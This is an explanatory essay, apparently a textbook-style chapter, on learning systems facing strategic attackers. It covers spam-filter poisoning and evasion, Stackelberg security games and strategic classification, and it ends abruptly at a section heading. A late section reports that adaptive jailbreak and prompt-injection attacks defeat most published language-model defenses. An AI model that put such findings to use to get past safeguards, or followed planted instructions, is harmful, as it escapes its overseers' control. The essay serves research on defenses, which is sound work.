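# Learning defenders facing adversaries who know how they learn

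## The game between a defender that learns and an attacker who knows how

Adversarial learning is the study of systems that learn from data while an opponent tries to make them fail. The defender is whoever runs such a system, such as a mail provider that filters spam, a police force that plans patrols, or a bank that scores loan applicants. The attacker is whoever gains when the defender makes a mistake. The defender is worst off when the attacker knows how it learns and supplies some of the data. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described spam filtering as a game between two such players, and they knew of no earlier systematic treatment.

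SpamBayes is a spam filter that scores messages by the words they contain. It gives each word a raw score of $s/(s+h)$, where $s$ is the share of spam messages that contain the word and $h$ is the share of legitimate messages that do. A score near 1 suggests spam, and a score near 0 suggests legitimate mail. The filter smooths these scores and combines the most informative ones to classify the whole message as spam, legitimate or unsure. Because mail changes over time, an organization that uses SpamBayes will retrain it every week or so on all the mail its users have received, including mail sent by spammers.

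*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes how a spammer could exploit a filter's retraining. The spammer sends messages that contain an entire English dictionary. The organization correctly labels them as spam, and at the next retraining every word in the dictionary looks more like spam than before. The scores of rare words change most. If a word appears in 5 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages, 101 dictionary messages raise its raw score from 0 to about 0.95. In the experiments, every label was correct, but adding 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000 caused the filter to put so much legitimate mail in the spam and unsure categories that most users would have had no reason to keep it. A defender who looked at message length would have noticed the attack, because when dictionary messages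 made up 2% of the mail, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the other messages together.

### Why ordinary learning theory gives no guarantee here

A standard learning method searches a family of rules for the one that errs least on past examples, usually with a penalty for complicated rules:

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{(x,y)} \ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda\,\rho(f)$$

Here $x$ is an input such as a message, $y$ its true label, $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong answer, $\rho$ a measure of how complicated the rule is and $\lambda$ the weight on that measure. Few errors on old data suggest few errors on new data only if both come from the same source in the same proportions. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call this the stationarity assumption and treat its failure as central to the problem. An attacker can violate this assumption by changing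 either the examples the defender trains on or the inputs that arrive afterwards.

Dalvi and colleagues explain that learning methods that track changing data don't solve this problem, because they allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier. A filter that retrains can catch up when people start writing about different things, but a spammer will change his messages again in response to the retrained filter.

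Retraining can still help. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Lowd and Meek found in 2005 that adding random or common words did not help spam get past a filter, but adding words typical of legitimate mail did. Retraining the filter countered this trick. The defender therefore has a good reason to keep learning from the attacker's mail, even though doing so makes the dictionary attack possible. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses, is the usual tool for working out which side does better.

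### One guard, two targets

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) includes a very small game that can introduce most of the terms. The defender has one guard and two targets, A and B. It can post the guard at A or B, or send the guard on vacation. The attacker picks one target. Each combination of choices gives each player a payoff, a number for how good the result is for that player. The table lists the defender's payoff first.

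| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Guard B | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Vacation | −1, 3 | −1, 1 |

The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either target. The attacker gains 3 at A and 1 at B. The attacker's payoffs make up its type, which a real defender often does not know.

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The attacker's best response is to attack B if the guard always stands at A, and to attack A if the guard always stands at B. The defender loses 1 every time in both cases, so it should use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Let the guard stand at A with probability $c$ and at B with probability $1-c$. An attack on A then gains the attacker $3(1-c)$ on average, and an attack on B gains $c$. These are equal at $c = 3/4$.

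Now suppose the defender can commit, meaning that it fixes its strategy in advance and the attacker sees it, believes it and responds to it. An attacker who has watched the building for a month knows how often the guard stands at each target, but not where the guard will be tonight. If $c$ is below 3/4, this attacker goes for A and the defender loses $1-c$ on average, which is more than 1/4. If $c$ is above 3/4, the attacker goes for B and the defender loses $c$ on average, which is more than 3/4. The defender therefore does best by committing to cover A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. The attacker is then indifferent between the targets, and if it chooses A, the defender's payoff is −1/4 and the attacker's is 3/4. This outcome is the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to its best strategy and the other, the follower, best-responds. The leader's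 payoff in this equilibrium is its Stackelberg value.

If the attacker cannot watch, both players choose without seeing the other's strategy, and the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. No pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium here, because one player would always gain by switching. Both must therefore randomize, and a player randomizes only between actions that give it the same average payoff. If the attacker targets A with probability $q$, the defender loses $1-q$ on average by guarding A and $q$ by guarding B, so $q = 1/2$. The attacker is again indifferent only when $c = 3/4$. Half the attacks target A, where they succeed a quarter of the time, and half target B, where they succeed three quarters of the time. The defender's payoff is therefore −1/2, and the attacker's is still 3/4.

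Commitment halves the defender's loss, from 1/2 to 1/4, even though the guard follows the same schedule in both versions and only the attacker's behavior differs. In the version without observation, an attacker sure to hit A would tempt the defender to keep the guard there permanently. The attacker has to allow for that unless the defender has visibly committed to its schedule.

A leader never does worse than in the simultaneous game if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. As Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) explain in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, the leader can always commit to its Nash strategy and get at least its Nash payoff. von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove the advantage of leading for a much wider class of games. Korzhyk and colleagues also prove that every optimal commitment is a Nash strategy if a guard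 who can cover some set of targets may also cover any part of that set, or none of it, which the vacation option allows. This is why the schedules in the guard game are identical. A defender in such a game can use the committed schedule without knowing whether the attacker is watching.

Outside security games, the two can differ. In another of their examples, the leader chooses a row and the follower a column. The top row gives the leader 1 if the follower picks left and 3 if the follower picks right. The bottom row gives 0 and 2, so the top row is always better for the leader by 1. The follower gets 1 for top-left or bottom-right and 0 otherwise. In simultaneous play, the leader picks top, the follower picks left, and the leader gets 1. Suppose the leader instead commits to a coin flip between the rows. The follower is then indifferent, and if it picks right, the leader averages 2.5, even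 though it plays the worse row half the time.

Commitment brings no extra payoff in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Deng, Schneider and Sivan note in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) that the Stackelberg and Nash equilibria coincide in such games. The guard game would be zero-sum if the attacker gained 1 at A instead of 3.

A defender who knows nothing about the attacker's payoffs can still play its maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed payoff against any opponent. In the guard game that means covering each target half the time, which guarantees −1/2. The committed schedule yields −1/4, so the defender gains 1/4 by knowing the attacker's type and acting on it. Korzhyk and colleagues observe that the attacker only has to see the schedule, while the defender has to know what the attacker wants. Usually the defender must learn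 this by watching attacks, so the attacker can profit by behaving as if A and B were worth the same to it.

A defender that learns as it goes needs a different measure of performance, since it won't play well at first. The usual one is regret, which is how much more the best single fixed action would have earned in hindsight. Suppose that over 100 nights the attacker hits A 60 times and B 40 times, and the guard is in the right place on 45 nights. The defender has lost on 55 nights but would have lost on only 40 by standing at A every night, so its regret is 15, or 0.15 per night. A no-regret algorithm drives that nightly average to zero as the nights go on, whatever the attacker does. A stricter version, swap regret, also counts what the defender could have gained by consistently replacing each action with some other one. But regret is calculated with the attacker's 100 moves held fixed,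 and an attacker who saw a guard at A every night would have gone to B. A defender can therefore have no regret and still have missed a commitment that would have changed what the attacker did.

### When the attacker is indifferent

The defender's payoff of −1/4 depended on the attacker choosing A even though B gave the attacker the same payoff. Game theorists call the outcome a strong Stackelberg equilibrium when the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. In the weak version, the follower breaks ties against the leader, and the defender in the guard game would get −3/4 from the same schedule.

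It is reasonable to assume that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor, because the defender can make the attacker strictly prefer A by shifting a little coverage away from it. With the guard at A 74% of the time, the attacker's expected payoff is 0.78 at A and 0.74 at B, so the attacker chooses A and the defender loses 0.26. A smaller shift brings the loss as close to 1/4 as the defender likes, but never exactly to 1/4. Under hostile tie-breaking, the game therefore has no best commitment, since the defender can always find a slightly better one. This is the main reason the literature settled on the strong version.

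A small shift in the schedule cannot always induce the attacker to choose the target the defender wants attacked. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, construct a game with four targets in which the defender can cover targets only in certain combinations, much as an air marshal has to fly out and back. In the strong equilibrium, the defender would get −1/3. But every small change to that schedule makes some other target more attractive to the attacker, so the defender can secure only about −2/3 near it. A quite different schedule secures nearly −1/2, so a defender who trusted the standard solution would have picked the wrong schedule.

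Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, show how common such ties are. They call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. For payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution, they prove that with probability one the optimal commitment is either a single fixed action and stable, or a mixed strategy and unstable. (Zero-sum games, which random draws almost never produce, are always stable.) In almost all games a nearby commitment still secures nearly the same payoff, so the leader can still get close to the Stackelberg value. But the exact optimal schedule is fragile because followers make mistakes. At 74% coverage of A, an attacker who carelessly picks B gives up only 0.04, and the defender's loss jumps from 0.26 to 0.74. Reducing coverage to 70% seems a worthwhile precaution, since the attacker would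 then give up 0.20 by picking B, while the defender's loss when the attacker chooses correctly would rise only from 0.26 to 0.30.

### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

An attacker can use evasion or poisoning against a defender that learns. Evasion means changing an input so that a fixed defender misjudges it, as when a spammer breaks up suspicious words with punctuation. Poisoning means changing the data the defender learns from, so that it learns the wrong thing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, uses these terms. Barreno and colleagues had earlier called the same attacks exploratory and causative.

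The dictionary attack uses poisoning to block good mail, but poisoning can also let bad mail in. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who wants to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that counts single words cannot tell the two apart. Once the filter has trained on the harmless message as legitimate mail, the pitch is much more likely to reach the inbox.

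Barreno and colleagues also write both attacks as games with a fixed order of moves. In the evasion game, the defender chooses a learning algorithm, and the attacker then chooses a method for producing inputs. The algorithm learns a rule from training data the attacker does not influence, and the attacker's method then produces inputs using whatever the attacker knows about the data and the rule. The poisoning game is the same except that the attacker also chooses how to produce training data, though it may control only a small fraction of them. In both games the defender moves first by committing to an algorithm, so an attacker who knows the algorithm can plan around it. Many defenders, however, chose their algorithm without considering how an attacker would respond.

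Such an attacker might know up to three things: the current rule, the learning algorithm and the training data. The current rule is enough for evasion, since the attacker can try out messages privately until one passes. An attacker that can't see the rule may be able to probe it by sending messages and watching which ones bounce. The attacker needs some idea of the algorithm to aim poisoning well, because it has to predict the rule after the next retraining. An attacker with both the algorithm and the data can compute the rule. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box if it knows little or nothing beyond the answers to its queries, and gray-box for the cases in between.

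Security research generally assumes that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. Barreno and colleagues think this is accurate in most cases, and where it isn't, they would rather overestimate the attacker than underestimate them. Vassilev and colleagues similarly justify white-box tests as a check against the worst case. The assumption is plausible for spam filters. Users had downloaded SpamBayes more than 700,000 times when Nelson and colleagues attacked it, and the same learning method ran in BogoFilter and in part of SpamAssassin, so a spammer could get a copy and study it. Training data are easier to protect, but only partly, because they have to resemble the mail that people really get, and a spammer can approximate that from their own mail.

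Keeping the data secret can still help. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) compares a fully informed attacker with one who lacks the defender's training data and its prior, the assumptions the model starts from. The second attacker uses a different sample from the same source and guesses the prior. On a regression problem, small changes to the input worked about equally well for both. With larger changes, the less informed attacker did much worse, and it never succeeded when the aim was to distort the model's whole range of predicted probabilities rather than just their average. This is one experiment on one simple model. It gives defenders a decent reason to keep training data private, but not to rely on that privacy, because a defense that depends on it would fail if the data leaked.

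## Training a classifier against the attacker's best evasion

A filter that retrains on last week's spam always lags behind the spammers' latest changes. If the defender knows what the attacker wants and what the attacker would lose by using each disguise, it can compute the attacker's best evasion and prepare the filter for it. Dalvi and colleagues did this for spam. They began by defining a payoff for each side.

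The filter sees a message as a list of features $x$, such as whether it contains a given word. The defender gets $u_C(\hat y, y)$ for giving the label $\hat y$ to a message whose true label is $y$, and pays $V_i$ to measure feature $i$. Measuring costs almost nothing for spam, but in counter-terrorism it can take a lot of staff and expensive equipment. The attacker gets $u_A(\hat y, y)$ and pays $W_i$ to change feature $i$. If the attacker sends $A(x)$ in place of $x$ and the defender uses the filter $C$, the expected payoffs are

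$$U_C = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\Big[u_C\big(C(A(x)),y\big) - \sum_i V_i\Big]$$

$$U_A = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\Big[u_A\big(C(A(x)),y\big) - W\big(x,A(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $W$ adds up the costs of all the changes. The attacker changes only spam, and only up to a point, because a heavily edited advertisement no longer sells anything.

A game theorist would now look for a Nash equilibrium. Dalvi and colleagues report that one always exists if each change either costs one unit or is impossible, but they left the general case open. An equilibrium is also hard to compute because there are so many possible filters. A filter labels every possible message, so $n$ yes-or-no features allow $2^n$ messages and $2^{2^n}$ filters. Three features give 256 filters, and ten give more than $10^{308}$. An equilibrium also assumes that the opponent plays optimally, which they thought unrealistic. They instead analyzed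 one move by each side, starting from an ordinary filter trained on clean mail. The attacker finds its best response to that filter, and the defender then finds its best response to the attacker.

### The cheapest disguise

The ordinary filter is naive Bayes, which treats features as independent once the label is known. It can therefore score a message by adding up one term per feature:

$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(+)}{P(-)} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid +)}{P(x_i\mid -)}$$

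Here + means spam and − means legitimate. This score is called the log-odds. The filter blocks a message if its log-odds exceed a threshold that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is:

$$\log\frac{u_C(-,-)-u_C(+,-)}{u_C(+,+)-u_C(-,+)}$$

The amount by which a message exceeds the threshold is its gap, and the attacker has to close it.

Suppose half of all mail is spam and the filter checks for three words. The defender gains 1 for each correct label, loses 1 for letting spam through and loses 10 for blocking a legitimate message. The threshold is then $\log(11/2)$, or about 1.7. The spammer's pitch contains "prize" but not "meeting" or "agenda", and the spammer gains 20 if it gets through.

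| Word | Share of spam with it | Share of legitimate mail with it | Possible change | Fall in log-odds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 80% | 2% | remove | 5.3 | 12 |
| meeting | 10% | 50% | add | 2.2 | 4 |
| agenda | 5% | 20% | add | 1.6 | 3 |

This combination of words is 85.5 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, so the log-odds are about 4.4 and the gap is 2.7. Removing "prize" would close the gap at a cost of 12. Adding "meeting" or "agenda" alone would not close it, but adding both lowers the log-odds by 3.8 and costs only 7. The spammer therefore adds both words, for a net gain of 13.

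With thousands of words, the attacker has to solve an integer program. Let $\delta_{i,v}$ be 1 if the attacker changes feature $i$ to the value $v$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\Delta_{i,v}$ be the resulting fall in log-odds:

$$\min \sum_{i,v} W_i(x_i,v)\,\delta_{i,v} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,v}\Delta_{i,v}\,\delta_{i,v} \ge \text{gap}(x), \quad \sum_v \delta_{i,v}\le 1 \text{ for each } i$$

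This is a relative of the knapsack problem, in which a hiker with a weight limit picks the most valuable set of items to carry. It is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But if the attacker rounds the log-odds to whole units, it can build the answer from the answers for smaller gaps, in time roughly proportional to the gap times the number of possible feature values. If every disguise would lose the attacker more than it would gain by getting through, it sends the message unchanged.

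### Correcting the filter

The defender can run the same calculation backward. When a message $x'$ arrives, the defender finds every original that the attacker would have turned into $x'$ and adds up their probabilities:

$$P_A(x'\mid +) = \sum_{x\,:\,A(x)=x'} P(x\mid +)$$

The corrected filter uses this number in place of $P(x'\mid +)$ and otherwise works as before.

In the three-word example, spam without "prize" passes the ordinary filter unchanged. The spammer adds whichever of the other two words are missing from spam with "prize", so all of it contains all three. This raises the share of spam with all three words from 0.4% to 80%, while only 0.2% of legitimate mail contains them all. The corrected filter blocks messages with all three words but lets through those that have "prize" and lack at least one of the others, because this attacker would never send spam in that form. The share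 of legitimate mail blocked therefore falls from 1.8% to 0.2%.

Dalvi and colleagues found the same side benefit in real mail. Their main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated attacker gained 20 points for each spam message that got through. It lost 1 point per added word in one scenario, 0.1 per added character in another, and 1 per word replaced with a synonym in a third. The table shows the share of spam each filter missed when the defender lost 10 points for each legitimate message it blocked.

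| Attack | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the corrected filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested |
| Adding words, priced per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, priced per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter also blocked two legitimate messages in every scenario, while the corrected filter blocked one in the synonym scenario and none in the others. Raising the penalty for blocking legitimate mail to 100 or 1,000 made both filters miss somewhat more spam but did not much change how they compared.

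The corrected filter achieved these results when it was given the attacker's exact costs and tested against the attacker it was built for. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, object that no real defender knows so much. Their filter treats the attacker's payoffs and beliefs as uncertain and averages over the attacks that would result. In a test on 4,601 messages, where the attacker could add one word, its accuracy stayed above 90%, though it fell as the uncertainty grew. This test also favored the defender, because the attacker's true payoffs lay at the center of the range the defender considered.

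### An attacker who expects the correction

In the three-word example, a spammer who knows about the corrected filter can simply send the original pitch. It contains "prize" and neither of the other words, so the corrected filter lets it through, and the spammer gains the full 20 instead of 13. If the defender returns to the ordinary filter, the spammer starts adding words again. *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) points out this limitation of the earlier work, in which the attacker responds to the initial filter but never to the adaptive one.

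Dalvi and colleagues also ran a repeated version of the game in which both sides kept adapting. In each round, the attacker trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and planned its disguises against that model, still looking only one round ahead. The corrected filter beat the ordinary one in every round, but the defender's payoff alternated between two values for as long as the game ran. When the attacker filled its spam with words typical of legitimate mail, those words stopped counting as evidence that a message was legitimate. The attacker then dropped them, and a round later they counted as evidence again.

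### Finding the disguise by trial and error

So far, the attacker has known every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call that unrealistic and study an attacker who can only send messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. The goal is to find a message that gets through and changes the attacker's intended message little more than the best possible disguise would, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter.

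They prove that this is feasible against any linear filter, meaning one that adds up a weight for each feature and compares the total with a threshold, as naive Bayes does. If features can take any numerical value, the attacker can get as close as it likes to the minimum cost, using a number of queries that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. If features are yes-or-no, working out whether a given feature can ever affect the result is NP-complete, so it might be hard even for someone who knew all the weights. The attacker can still find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, again with polynomially many queries.

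An attack that needs only a polynomial number of queries can still require a lot of email. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labeled, one using naive Bayes and the other using maximum entropy. They then simulated the attack 1,000 times for each filter and word list.

| Words the attacker could use | Filter | Median queries | Most queries | Median words changed |
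|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | naive Bayes | 261,000 | 6,472,000 | 23 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | maximum entropy | 119,000 | 646,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 common words | naive Bayes | 25,000 | 656,000 | 34 |
| 1,000 common words | maximum entropy | 10,000 | 95,000 | 12 |

More than half of the disguises had a cost within 17% of the minimum, and none exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. These figures exclude the runs that failed at the start (16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy), in which the attacker never found a single word that changed the filter's decision.

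A mail provider might notice a test account that receives 10,000 variations on one advertisement. But Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyze, and they say that an attacker with some knowledge of the domain would need far fewer queries. So hiding the filter makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it. They leave open how well the attack would work against a filter that retrains often, since retraining may make what the attacker has learned useless.

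### Committing to a filter first

Since a determined attacker can learn the filter, the defender might as well choose one that still works when the attacker knows it. Suppose that in the three-word example getting through is worth only 10 to the spammer. The ordinary filter still fails, because adding "meeting" and "agenda" costs 7. But the defender could commit to blocking every message that contains "prize". The spammer would then have to remove the word to get through, which costs 12, so he would stop disguising messages. The filter would stop 80% of spam and block 2% of legitimate mail. The defender's average payoff per message would be 0.69, compared with −0.10 for the ordinary filter under attack.

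This works only if the defender doesn't retrain the classifier after the spammer stops disguising messages. At that point, the few messages with all three words are only twice as common in spam as in legitimate mail, well below the threshold of 5.5 to 1. A defender who retrained on this mail would start letting them through, and the spammer would start adding words again.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, turn this idea into a training method, the Stackelberg prediction game. The defender chooses the weights $w$ of a filter with score $f_w(x)$. The follower, who stands for everyone who sends mail, sees the filter and moves each training message from $x_i$ to $\dot x_i$. The defender solves

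$$\min_w \; \sum_i c_i\,\ell_D\big(f_w(\dot x_i),y_i\big) + \frac{\rho_D}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where the moved messages are the senders' best response:

$$\dot x \in \arg\min_{x'} \; \sum_i c'_i\,\ell_A\big(f_w(x'_i),y_i\big) + \frac{\rho_A}{2n}\sum_i \lVert x'_i-x_i\rVert^2$$

The losses $\ell_D$ and $\ell_A$ measure how bad a score is for each side, and $c_i$ and $c'_i$ weight the messages. A larger $\rho_A$ penalizes senders more for changing their messages, and $\rho_D$ discourages extreme weights in the filter. If the senders have several best responses, the defender assumes they will choose the one that is worst for it, which is how a weak Stackelberg equilibrium breaks ties.

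Training the filter means solving one optimization problem nested inside another, which is NP-hard even when everything is linear. Brückner and Scheffer simplify their version by assuming that the senders' loss is smooth and convex and that senders can move a message anywhere in the space of features. Each message then has a unique best response, so there are no ties to break. That response is $\dot x_i = x_i + \tau_i w$, a shift along the filter's weights. The defender needs to track only one number $\tau_i$ for each message, and the two problems become one that standard software can handle. The software may find only a local optimum, a solution that no small adjustment improves. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) credits work from 2020 with the first step toward finding the global optimum, for a special subclass of these games.

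In the simplest version, senders want only low scores. The solution then amounts to requiring a wider safety margin for spam than for legitimate mail, because spammers will change their messages to lower their scores.

Brückner and Scheffer tested the method on four collections of email. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the 4,000 oldest in a collection, then ran it on the later mail in date order. This gave 80 comparisons between each pair of methods, 20 per collection. The best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than a support vector machine, a standard method that ignores the attacker, in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. It did significantly better than a filter based on a Nash equilibrium in 16 comparisons and significantly worse in 14, so having the defender commit first brought almost no advantage. A version that assumed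 the attacker wanted to hurt the defender as much as possible did significantly worse than the Nash filter in 57 comparisons and significantly better in 2.

These results are limited as evidence about commitment, because the real spammers in these collections were responding to the filters of their own day and never saw the ones under test. The experiment measures how well each filter worked as it aged. The game-based filters had little or no advantage on the one collection that covered only a few months, and their lead on the others shrank as the training set grew.

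### Trading stealth against effect

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues reverse the order of moves, so that the attacker picks a disguise and the defender then tunes its filter to it. This seems a fair description of a defender who can retune quickly once an attack shows up in the data, though Brückner and Scheffer think the order is wrong. In one of Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues' examples, malware sends spam from infected computers, and the defender raises an alarm whenever a computer sends too many messages. The attacker can avoid the alarm by sending fewer messages, but it earns very little if it sends almost none. The defender would like a lower limit, but too low a limit would flag ordinary users. The two sides can reach a point where neither wants to change its choice. In their simulations, a feature that distinguished good from bad well at first was sometimes of little use at that point, so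 a defender who pays for data should consider how useful it will be after the attacker has adjusted.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) works out the whole equilibrium for a game of this kind. An attacker who chooses behavior $v$ earns a reward $R(v)$ and loses $c_d$ if the defender detects it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus $c_{fa}$ for each false alarm. A user is an attacker with probability $p$, and normal users choose $v$ with probability $P_N(v)$.

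Neither side can usually afford to be predictable, so both randomize. The defender needs only simple rules, each of which flags any behavior whose reward to the attacker reaches some threshold. It picks the threshold at random, and across most of the range it chooses the threshold at reward $r_i$ with probability

$$\beta_i = \frac{r_i - r_{i-1}}{c_d}$$

An attacker who chooses a slightly more rewarding attack then gains $r_i - r_{i-1}$, but the expected loss from detection rises by the same amount, so the attacker is no better off.

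The attacker, for its part, imitates normal users, but only in the more rewarding part of the range. Wherever detection is possible but not certain, it chooses behavior $v$ with probability

$$\alpha_v = \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\,P_N(v)$$

This makes the defender indifferent to whether it flags $v$, because the expected gain from catching attackers, $p\,\alpha_v c_d$, equals the expected loss from false alarms, $(1-p)P_N(v)c_{fa}$. In one of their examples, one user in five is an attacker, who can hit a server up to 100 times for a reward of 1 per hit, with $c_d = 120$ and $c_{fa} = 140$. Each extra hit raises the chance of detection by 1/120. Over most of the range it uses, the attacker chooses each number of hits about 4.7 times as often as a normal user does.

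The random rule guarantees the defender at least its equilibrium payoff however the attacker behaves, which partly answers the complaint that equilibria assume a perfect opponent. But the model assumes that the attacker keeps its reward even when caught. Dritsoula and colleagues say this assumption fits fake news and malicious apps, which do their damage before anyone removes them, but not a spam filter that blocks a message before anyone reads it.

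They also tested how much a second source of data helps the defender. The defender first counted visits to a valuable server, then also measured how many of a user's connections failed. Its payoff rose while the attacker did not know about the new measure. When both sides knew, most of the improvement disappeared, though the defender still did better than with one measure.

### Defenses that had faced only old attacks

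By 2025 the same problem had returned with language models. Developers want to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce harmful material, and prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. Many papers tested their defenses on fixed collections of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 such defenses with methods tuned to each. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, and none of the 12 proved robust. On a selected subset of tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a red-teaming competition, taken together, succeeded every time.

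Some of these defenses trained the model on examples of attacks, much as a spam filter trains on old spam. One reported that attackers succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed benchmark, but attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against it 96% of the time. They compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Recomputing the best attack against the current model throughout training did produce meaningful robustness in that work, but only against the kinds of attack included in the training.

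Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not study how little would be enough to break each defense. They accept that detectors, which screen a model's inputs or outputs, can still stop unsophisticated attackers. But a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks is very little evidence that a defense will stop an attacker who has studied it.

Work in 2026 has mostly confirmed this. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defenses that stopped nearly all fixed attacks let through as many as 50% of attacks adapted to them. The paper attributes this partly to training examples that covered too few strategies. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that earlier work on AI agents that browse the web included only limited testing with adaptive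 attacks.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations against an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked the secrets it was meant to protect. Only a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, held up, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits a defender who can specify in advance what must not get out, which is much easier for a password than for spam.

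## Published decision rules, the people who respond to them, and retraining

A spammer who gets a message past a filter always harms the defender, but a loan applicant who gets past a bank's scoring rule may be someone the bank wants to lend to. Like mail providers, though, banks, schools and employers have to deal with people who know what a rule measures and will try to change the measurement. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of school admissions. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, but if a school selected children on that basis, parents could buy many books and never open them.

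Strategic classification is the problem of choosing a rule that still works after people have responded to it. The defender publishes a rule $f$ that accepts or rejects people according to their features $x$. Each person sees the rule and can move to other features $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$, which they do if acceptance is worth more to them than the move costs. Moving doesn't affect whether they are truly qualified, which depends only on their original features through $h(x)$. If $\Delta(x)$ is a person's best response, the defender's problem is

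$$\max_f \; \Pr_x\big[f(\Delta(x)) = h(x)\big]$$

The defender moves first and the people respond, as in Brückner and Scheffer's spam game, but the payoffs differ. These people want a good outcome for themselves and don't care whether the defender makes a mistake. Hardt and colleagues point out that zero-sum models fit this problem poorly, since both sides gain when a good college admits a good student. So the defender has a reason to consider how much its rule burdens the people who deserve to pass.

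### Who pays for an accurate cutoff

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a small example that shows where the cost falls. People have scores from 1 to 100, and those with 50 or more are qualified. Raising a score costs one third per point, and acceptance is worth 1. A person will climb one or two points to reach the cutoff, but not three, because three points cost as much as acceptance is worth. The table shows the results for four cutoffs, with one person at each score.

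| Published cutoff | Who moves up to it | Who gets the wrong decision | Total effort by qualified people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 and 49 | 48 and 49, accepted | 0 |
| 51 | 49 and 50 | 49, accepted | 1/3 |
| 52 | 50 and 51 | nobody | 1 |
| 53 | 51 and 52 | 50, rejected | 1 |

A cutoff of 52 classifies everyone correctly, but the qualified people at 50 and 51 must now spend 2/3 and 1/3 units of effort to reach it. They would have needed none if nobody could change their score. The unqualified people, who are the reason for the higher cutoff, spend no effort. Braverman and Garg call the effort of qualified people the cost of strategy, and they subtract it from accuracy to get a rule's efficiency. By that measure, 52 is still the best cutoff in the table. If there were ten people at 50 and ten at 51, their effort would total 10, and the defender would do better to publish 50 and accept two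 mistakes.

People also differ in how easily they can raise a score. Suppose each point costs members of one group 1/6, perhaps because they can afford tutors, and members of another 1/2. At a cutoff of 52, the first group's unqualified members at 47, 48 and 49 all get in. In the second group, reaching the cutoff would cost the qualified person at 50 a total of 1, so they don't try and the defender rejects them. The second group's cost of strategy is 1/2, half its value in the original example, because one of its two affected members has given up. Braverman and Garg contrast their measure with an older one, social burden, which counts the least effort each qualified person would need to get in, whether or not they do. The second group's social burden rises from 1 to 3/2. A separate cutoff of 51 for the second group would classify all its members correctly, but a defender may not be allowed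 to treat groups differently, or may not know who belongs to which. Braverman and Garg focus on rules that accept some people only with a certain probability, which can do better than any cutoff.

### Computing the best rule

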